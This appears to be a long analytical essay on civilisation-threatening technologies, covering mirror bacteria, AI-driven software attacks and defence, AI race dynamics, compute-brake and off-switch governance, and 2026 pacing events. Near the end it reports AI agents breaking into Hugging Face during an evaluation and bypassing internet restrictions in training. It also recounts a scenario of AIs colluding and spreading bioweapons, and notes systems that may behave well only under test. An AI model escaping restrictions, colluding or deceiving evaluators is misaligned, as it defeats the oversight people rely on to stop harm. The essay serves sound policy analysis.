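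The immune system identifies microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and it has to cut up many foreign proteins before it can respond to them fully. Its enzymes fit natural proteins and would have trouble cutting mirror-image ones. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would find fewer nutrients they could use, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that the lack of predators might let them spread anyway, and that engineers could adapt them to more kinds of food.

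Several of the defenses would also work less well against mirror bacteria. Ordinary sequencing relies on enzymes that copy or handle natural DNA, so Esvelt's network would probably not detect a mirror bacterium unless someone built special equipment. Bringing R below 1 among humans wouldn't end the danger if people kept catching the disease from soil, animals or plants. Filters and far-UVC should still work, since neither depends on the handedness of molecules, but they work indoors and couldn't protect a forest. Shulman noted that protecting farmland would add enormously to the cost of his sealed buildings, because feeding one person takes thousands of square feet of greenhouse.

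Adamala and her co-authors therefore proposed that nobody should make mirror bacteria. According to The Biologist, some of them had worked toward creating mirror life before deciding against it, and they don't believe anyone is pursuing mirror bacteria now. Researchers would also lose little by holding back, because chemists can go on studying single mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, as possible drugs. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarized by the United Nations University, describes the risks of these molecules as low and those of mirror life that can copy itself as "extraordinarily high".

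Other institutions have since taken up the idea. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the WHO called catastrophic harm plausible in guidance issued in February 2026. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium and that two American funders have refused to pay for work on mirror organisms. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American officials to start on laws and treaties early because these take so long, and treats countermeasures and resilience only as "constrained contingencies".

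The evidence for the danger is indirect because nobody can test an organism that doesn't exist, and Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still call mirror life hypothetical in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*. Even so, the case supports Ćirković's belief that researchers can sometimes spot a black ball years before anyone could draw it. Mirror life is also hard to create, which limits how much the warning helps attackers.

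However, restraint has to be nearly universal. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quotes Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the scientists behind the warning, as saying that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". If ten laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each had a 0.1 percent chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try that year would be about 1 percent. If better tools raised the number of laboratories to 300, the chance would be about 26 percent.

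## Software security as a test of hardening

Software suits decentralized defense better than any other field. A program is a fixed text with a finite number of flaws, and an attacker who can't steal a password or trick an employee has to use one of them. Malicious code can't break into a program that has no flaw to exploit, whereas a large enough bomb can destroy even a perfectly built house. When developers correct a flaw, it disappears from every copy of the program that receives the correction, and correcting one more copy costs almost nothing.

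Defenders can also search for flaws first, because developers can test a program before releasing it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. If hardening can't keep up even in software, it has little chance in fields where each repair is expensive.

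### New code, slow updates and old devices

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers fix 90 percent of the remaining ones each year. If they make no other changes, one flaw is left after three years. If new features add 100 flaws a year, the number settles at about 111, so the defense never reaches the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. If checks before release catch 90 percent of the new flaws, the number settles at about 11.

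A software patch protects only the devices that install it. If half of the unpatched devices install it every 30 days, 125,000 out of a million are still exposed after 90 days. These devices may be in more danger than before, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Some devices never get a patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them.

Companies also keep old versions of software because an update might break something that depends on them. In 2026, IBM's software company Red Hat started Lightwell, a project to rewrite patches for older versions still in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes its first results, fixes for over 400 new flaws in widely used Java code. The project has $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, and its early users include large banks. Schools, hospitals and small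 government agencies rarely have that kind of help.

### How well AI can attack a network

In 2026 AI models became able to find and exploit software flaws largely on their own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability partly with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

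In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

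In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which involved industrial equipment and which the earlier version had never finished. OpenAI has since reported 7 successes in 10 on The Last Ones for its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

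The simulated attack is easier than most real ones. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure there was a path to full control. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI is building simulations with active defenses, which would be a better test of hardening.

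AISI also estimates how fast this ability is growing, using shorter tasks that each test a particular skill. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert needs for them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growth of almost sixfold a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

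The trend is clearer than the exact rate. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they cannot measure the upper limit of its ability. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, which understates what the best models can do.

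### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

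In OpenAI's Daybreak program, most defenders use a general model with some restrictions relaxed, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more capable and permissive version, goes only to defenders whose identity and purpose OpenAI has verified (*Daybreak*, 2026). In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for ordinary defensive work and Daybreak Red for specialized work such as authorized test attacks. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that security companies can use the models on their customers' behalf but can't pass the models on. Safeguards can include logging and an agreed list of systems to test.

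Both companies have committed money to reaching more defenders. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access, and in August Anthropic started a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

### What defenders found and what they fixed

The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

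Results are much slower for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in such projects. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
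| Reports that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws. The real share could be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check, and some of them are wrong. Users may also not have installed the patches.

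The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 of them new since early September. The ledger lists a flaw only after the period for private repair has ended, which probably explains part of the gap between 217 and 629. VulnCheck also takes the ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of its own findings, so they are evidence of poor sorting rather than delay.

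VulnCheck has a stronger case about the quality of the reports. In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner that leaves more of the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six as minor flaws. The outside firms' 94 percent confirmation rate is a poor measure of quality because it counts real flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't consider worth fixing.

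Companies repair their own code much faster. Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reported in June that reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its security tool as fixed since March, and it claimed another 500,000 fixes based on automatic checks. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and their figures don't show how serious the flaws were. Still, companies have an advantage over volunteer projects because they can order someone to fix a flaw.

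Many important projects depend on very few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the new reports have increased the mail to the security inbox of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called his project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept sending duplicate reports. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

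OpenAI is trying to send maintainers finished repairs instead. In Patch the Planet, paid security researchers check each finding, remove duplicates and test a patch before a maintainer sees it. More than 30 projects signed up, and a first five-day effort produced dozens of accepted patches. Maintainers still have to trust the people who send the code.

The complaints from Linux are also partly good news for defenders. If similar AI tools tend to find the same flaws, a defender who searches first with a good model will find many of the flaws that an attacker would find later. If the two searches were independent, they would overlap less, and the defender would miss more of what the attacker finds. But the overlap also means that if a model finds a flaw and nobody patches it, the next attacker with a similar model will probably find it too.

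### The adaptation buffer

The head start lasts only until attackers can get similar models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from malicious actors by controlling chips, models and their use.

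She accepts that terrorists might use advanced AI for catastrophic attacks, but she thinks access limits can't hold for long. Building the best model costs more each year, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent control would become more invasive and less effective every year, so a policy of restricting AI models could lead to something like Bostrom's Panopticon.

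Toner would use the delay to prepare instead. For software, that means training the operators of vital infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery after a major attack. Governments and companies can lengthen the delay by temporarily holding back new capabilities, or by predicting them earlier so that preparation starts sooner. She doesn't promise that this will be enough, since progress could be too fast or the repairs too hard. She limits the argument to misuse by people and excludes AI systems that escape human control.

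The size of the buffer depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Their developers can't monitor users or withdraw the models after release, and users can often undo their training to refuse harmful requests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a February model on the shorter tasks and a November model on The Last Ones. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, defenders with the best model can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as attackers with an open one can.

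Both models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat the jump to Mythos Preview on the same schedule. The first evidence is mixed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that anyone can now download it. In joint tests by AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

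On average, however, Kimi K3 completed only 17 of the 32 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the best models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. The buffer was therefore a little over three months for occasional success, but it had not yet ended for reliable success.

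Repairs are far slower than that. If maintainers made nearly all of their 629 patches in the seven months after Glasswing began, they fixed about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, fixing the other 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years. Even if only a quarter of those reports needed a patch, roughly the share at curl, the work would take about a year, and new reports keep arriving. Maintainers can reduce the danger by fixing the worst flaws first, but by May they had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious ones. Many of those reports were still recent then.

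### Who supplies the time and who does the repairs

VulnCheck traced 442 publicly registered flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited two. It takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Skeptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* add that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. But a successful head start for defenders would also result in few attacks, so the low number can't settle whether the danger was small or the defense worked. The figures also reveal little about flaws that haven't been made public.

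One flaw can still matter a great deal. In October OpenAI researchers found one in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. Higgins reports in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that it put broad parts of the web at risk. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its newer partners could affect more than 100 million people. Being affected is very different from being killed, and neither example comes close to showing that software attacks could devastate civilization.

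For software, the evidence favors hardening over policing. Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders months to prepare without anyone monitoring the general public, and thousands of developers could make repairs without waiting for a central authority. Universal surveillance would have worked poorly, since an attack on a computer can look like ordinary programming and come from a country that refuses to take part.

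But a few companies decided who got this head start, and they began with large technology firms. By June, Anthropic had chosen about 200 organizations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. Buterin's complaint about giving a few people opaque power applies here, although a company that can withhold a model has much less power over people than a government that can watch them in their homes.

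The arrangement is also fragile because it depends on every capable developer restricting access. If five companies reach the same ability and each independently has a 90 percent chance of restricting it for six months, the chance that all five do so is 59 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan object to relying on access limits as the main defense, since one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could end the protection. They think resilience distributes the burden better, but admit that it requires many institutions to cooperate and that the US government has been bad at organizing this.

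Money also limits hardening. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who noticed that Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests the more tokens it used. Breunig concludes that defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Defenders who use the same software can share the expense. If an attacker spends $1 million searching a program that 10,000 companies use, $200 from each company pays for a search twice as large. Each company would still prefer the others to pay, and a hospital with its own unusual system has nobody to share the expense with.

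Funding searches for flaws doesn't fund repairs, however. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, calls for sustained investment because fixes are "only the beginning". By the summer, companies and foundations had started at least five joint projects to help maintainers, and the US government had announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to receive and patch flaws faster.

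The number of flaws maintainers can fix is their repair rate multiplied by the time they have. At 90 patches a month, they could fix about 14 percent of the 4,458 unpatched flaws in another seven months, or 28 percent in fourteen. To clear the backlog in seven months, they would have to work about seven times as fast. Holding models back gets harder as the cost of matching them falls, so the larger gains probably have to come from faster repairs.

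## AI as a possible black ball

So far, people have used AI as a tool to attack or defend software. A sufficiently capable AI system might itself be a black ball, and it would fit more than one of the types Bostrom describes.

AI would create a Type-1 vulnerability if it gave destructive skills to people who lack them. If one person in a million is willing to cause a catastrophe, there is a 3 percent chance that Esvelt's 30,000 skilled people include one. If AI coaching raised their number to 3 million, the chance would be 95 percent. The trial with mid-2025 models found no sign of such a large effect on beginners, but an AI system could also discover weapons unknown to human experts. Nielsen stresses this danger in *ASI Existential Risk* (2025). An AI system that obeyed its users perfectly could still find black balls for them, so making AI controllable would not remove the Type-1 danger.

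Type-2a covers the companies and governments that develop AI. Bostrom imagines a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take more risk.

Suppose two developers each have a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they launch it now, or 2 percent if they spend another year on safety. If both launch now or both wait, each has an even chance of winning the market. If only one launches now, it wins. Each values winning at 100, seeing the rival win at 20, and a catastrophe at 0.

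| Value to a developer | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| It launches now | 90 | 54 |
| It waits | 59 | 18 |

Launching now is better whatever the rival does, so both launch. Each gets 54 instead of 59, and the rest of the world faces five times the risk. If each valued the rival's victory at 95 instead of 20, a developer that could trust its rival to wait would do better to wait too. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman reach similar conclusions with a more general model. More teams, more hostility between them, and better information about how far along everyone is can each increase the danger.

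Bostrom also lists AI among the technologies that could make a first strike safe, along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones. A note to his paper describes a third kind of Type-2a case, in which rulers devastate civilization by killing their own people. Mass murder now tends to provoke revolt and wreck the economy, but a ruler with an AI police force and robot workers would have less to fear from either. He adds that such a ruler would have less reason to kill, since the police could keep order without killing and automation could meet everyone's needs. This scenario creates a problem for his remedy, the Panopticon, which relies on AI to watch everyone. A government that built it to stop Type-1 attackers would already have much of the technology the note describes.

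An AI system that escapes human control fits the typology less well. Its launch could be a Type-0 accident if nobody suspected a flaw, or a Type-2a gamble if the developers knew the risk and went ahead. But unlike strange matter, an AI system pursuing its own goals might adapt to attempts to stop it.

### Liability and a brake on computing power

Buterin thinks AI differs from other technology because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses humans. He wants developers to build AI as tools rather than as highly autonomous agents. Brain-computer interfaces and similar devices could later connect people more closely with AI, until superintelligence combines humans and machines.

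Vitalik Buterin found one objection to his first essay especially convincing. It held that defensive technologies might be enough if humanity had fifty years, but that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three, so dangerous work must be slowed as well as protection sped up. In *d/acc* he therefore asks what regulation he would support if the danger were high and might be only five years away.

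He is wary of rules that fit only today's technology. California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety testing for models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then reported training a leading model for about $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Buterin's first choice is liability, which doesn't depend on a cost threshold. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Users who had to pay for damage would prefer AI that follows instructions closely. Many of them couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. Developers of open models lose control once others have a copy, and he thinks the law could reasonably be stricter with developers who keep control. Liability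 doesn't give people a reason to be careful if they expect to be above the law or don't expect anyone to survive to sue them.

If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. A simpler version would have owners register their AI hardware and prove where it is. The more advanced version works through the hardware itself:

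1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, each issue a cryptographic signature. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three.
3. The signatures are the same for every device. Nobody can authorize one data center without authorizing all of them.
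4. If AI systems start to behave in ways that risk a catastrophe, any one of the bodies can withhold its signature, and all the equipment stops within about a week.

A translated version of the essay, *Vitalik's new article* (2025), gives further reasons for this design. The system is all or nothing, so governments would find it hard to exempt their armed forces. Weekly signatures would be such a nuisance that nobody would want to extend the system to laptops. A large cut in computing power might also decide a fast confrontation between people and a runaway AI. Buterin prefers this design to the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. He thinks any limits should apply equally to everyone.

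Computing power is a promising chokepoint. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data centers are easy to detect, and that governments can count chips and keep people from getting them. A few companies also dominate the chip supply. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

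But the brake would take years to become effective, because existing hardware has no such chip. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and all new industrial hardware has the chip from a certain date. Hardware without the chip would still provide more than 10 percent of the total for 3.3 years, and more than 1 percent for 6.6 years. A government that waited to build the brake until it saw a dangerous AI system would be far too late.

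Requiring three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body had a one in a thousand chance of failing to sign in any week, through a mistake or a dispute, the chance of an unwanted shutdown within a year would be about 14 percent. Hospitals and power companies might depend on AI by then. A state could also remove the chips from its own hardware, and the bodies could only report it.

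Better software would gradually undo the cut. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could make up for a 90 percent cut in about 27 months. The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers also need computing power for experiments. Buterin accepts that both his proposals are stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. He still thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

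A critic told Buterin that such a pause was naive without military enforcement, which would never happen. Coinlive reported that Buterin agreed it would be daunting but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. That is a fair reply to someone with a better plan, but it doesn't explain what would happen if one large country refused to install the chips.

### Whether defenders would have strong AI too

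*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. In its darker ending, AI secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, infects almost everyone, and then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray. Buterin replied in July, and Kokotajlo (2025) shared the reply on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

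Buterin objects that the scenario makes the attacker vastly more capable while everyone else's defenses barely improve. If AI can cure cancer within a few years, as the scenario also supposes, people should be able to use it to protect themselves. As a rough guess, better indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing by three, and stronger immune defenses in the airways by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission eighteenfold, enough to reduce the number of people infected by each measles case from between 12 and 18 to about one or fewer.

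He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Programmers have been reducing the number of bugs per thousand lines of code for decades, and he expects AI to continue this until attackers have little to exploit. Someone facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could have their own AI adviser, which wouldn't need to be equally clever because pointing out a trick is often easier than inventing one. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the critiques in *AI #125*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, and both he and Kokotajlo replied to them.

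Buterin's argument is weak because it assumes the defenders' AI is on their side. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese systems collude, and people trust AI with the economy and the armed forces. Air filters and virus detectors would not help much if the attacking AI had designed the detectors and ran the factories that made the filters. Defenses would have to come from systems that the dangerous AI neither built nor controlled.

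Hardening protects better against people who misuse AI than against an AI system that can outthink its opponents. Defenders have had a head start in software because criminals usually have to wait for a stolen or open copy of the best model. If the best model is itself the attacker, it has the head start instead.

More money may not close this gap. Suppose, in the earlier model, that a system has 100 weak points that the defenders would recognize if they looked hard enough, and five that only a more capable mind would recognize. Defenders who spend ten times as much may find all of the first 100, but the other five stay open, so saturation works only against attackers who look for the same weak points as the defenders.

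Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that defenders would win even with equally capable AI. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he considers a world where careful developers have AI that does what they want while careless ones lose control of theirs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what humans can. Destroying is often easier than protecting, and an out-of-control AI could release a disease or poison farmland regardless of the harm to people. The careful developers have to obey laws, persuade governments, and check their own AI's work because they don't fully trust it. Many measures that might stop the rogue AI, such as breaking into computers around the world to look for copies, would be illegal or politically unthinkable.

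The number of developers matters here as the number of attackers did earlier. If 100 developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. The world could therefore have to survive an unsafe AI system even if nearly all systems are safe. Byrnes's argument is strongest if the first such system can act quickly and alone, and weaker if early failures are clumsy, because people would then see the danger and accept drastic measures more readily.

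Nielsen suggests changing the goal from provably safe superintelligence to provably beneficial surveillance. That would address the threat from people who might use an obedient AI to find a black ball. To address out-of-control AI, the surveillance would have to cover computers as well as people. Monitoring large data centers might be enough as long as dangerous AI needs them. If such AI could run on ordinary computers, monitoring would have to include homes, much as it would for easy nukes.

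### Building an off switch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. They expect the current course to end in human extinction. They propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere on demand. At some point, governments would use it to halt frontier AI, possibly for decades. Locks like those in *d/acc* could be part of the Off Switch, but Buterin wants a pause of only a year or two, in which people build defenses. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because biological weapons, for example, look much easier to make than to defend against.

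They compare their plan with three alternatives. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies competing under few rules. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to attack any project that gets too far ahead. They rated the risks using their own judgment.

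| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Sabotage could substitute for a treaty only if AI projects were secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival states to see their progress and damage them. It also depends on training runs needing many thousands of chips in one place, which may not remain true.

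The halt gets better ratings in the table partly because the ratings assume it works. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI, and isn't a complete strategy. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the Off Switch, since humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. But a working Off Switch would give whoever controls it great power over the world economy, so the questions about abuse of surveillance also apply to it.

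Past moratoria offer some guidance on pausing AI. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes temporary ones, such as the 1974 pause in research on recombinant DNA, from bans that may never end, such as those on human cloning. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing is in the second group because the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground made much of it permanent. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the treaty came only after another round of explosions. These bans cost the countries that accepted them little money, whereas a halt on AI would stop one of the world's most profitable industries.

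A pause might make the danger worse if chips piled up during it, a problem known as a compute overhang. If the world's computing power doubled each year during a three-year pause, the first developers to resume could use eight times as much as before, and AI might then improve too quickly for anyone to respond. An agreement that also limited chip production would reduce this risk.

### AI as normal technology

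In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise behind calls for a halt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades because organizations had to learn to use them. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world, and argue that even a very capable system has only as much power as people give it. Companies can limit its access, monitor and audit what it does, and install automatic cutoffs, as engineers do with other dangerous machines.

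They also doubt that an AI would misunderstand its instructions disastrously without warning, because one that took orders that literally would fail at small tasks first, and nobody would put it in charge of large ones. They expect competition between companies to reward safety where regulators do their job. In California, the robotaxi company Cruise lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, while its more careful rival Waymo kept expanding.

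As with software, they prefer resilience to restricting who has powerful AI. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few companies, whereas resilience helps against misuse whether or not superintelligence is possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case for resilience against people who misuse AI, but their argument is less convincing about loss of control. A system capable enough to recognize a test might behave well in small jobs and differently in large ones, which they treat as an engineering problem for developers to solve. And learning from accidents worked with robotaxis because a single crash hurts few people. If the first serious AI failure could kill 15 percent of humanity, developers might not get a chance to fix the system afterward.

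### Pacing in 2026

The race described in Bostrom's note was already influencing company policy early in 2026. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This matches the first table's prediction for a developer that can't count on its rival to wait.

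By summer some people were asking what a good outcome would require. In July, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released a proposal called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as an attempt to describe how humanity could rise to the occasion. "Pacing" became the common word for a coordinated slowdown, as in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

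In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it and agreed about pacing, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. Evaluators inside each company would address part of the race problem, because a developer willing to wait if its rival waits needs to know what the rival is doing. They wouldn't help with a rival determined to win.

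OpenAI did stop some work on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model.

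Both sides can find support in these events. AI systems did things that their developers had tried to prevent, which is a problem for anyone who relies on limiting access. But people noticed the failures, stopped the systems and changed the safeguards before a catastrophe, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A company can pause alone when the problem is in its own systems, but these pauses did not oblige competitors to wait.

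Governments moved more cautiously. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing called simply an AI dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which matters for a Type-2a vulnerability, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

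Four days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

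In the two-developer example, launching early was worth 31 more than waiting if the rival waited, and 36 more if the rival launched. An agreement would therefore have to penalize a defector by more than 36 to make waiting the better choice in both cases. An accord without legal penalties imposes only a loss of reputation, and it binds no Chinese company. The US-China dialogue that week could eventually lead to a treaty that covers both countries, but neither agreement limited computing power or included a shared way to stop a training run.

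## One guardian AI or many defending ones

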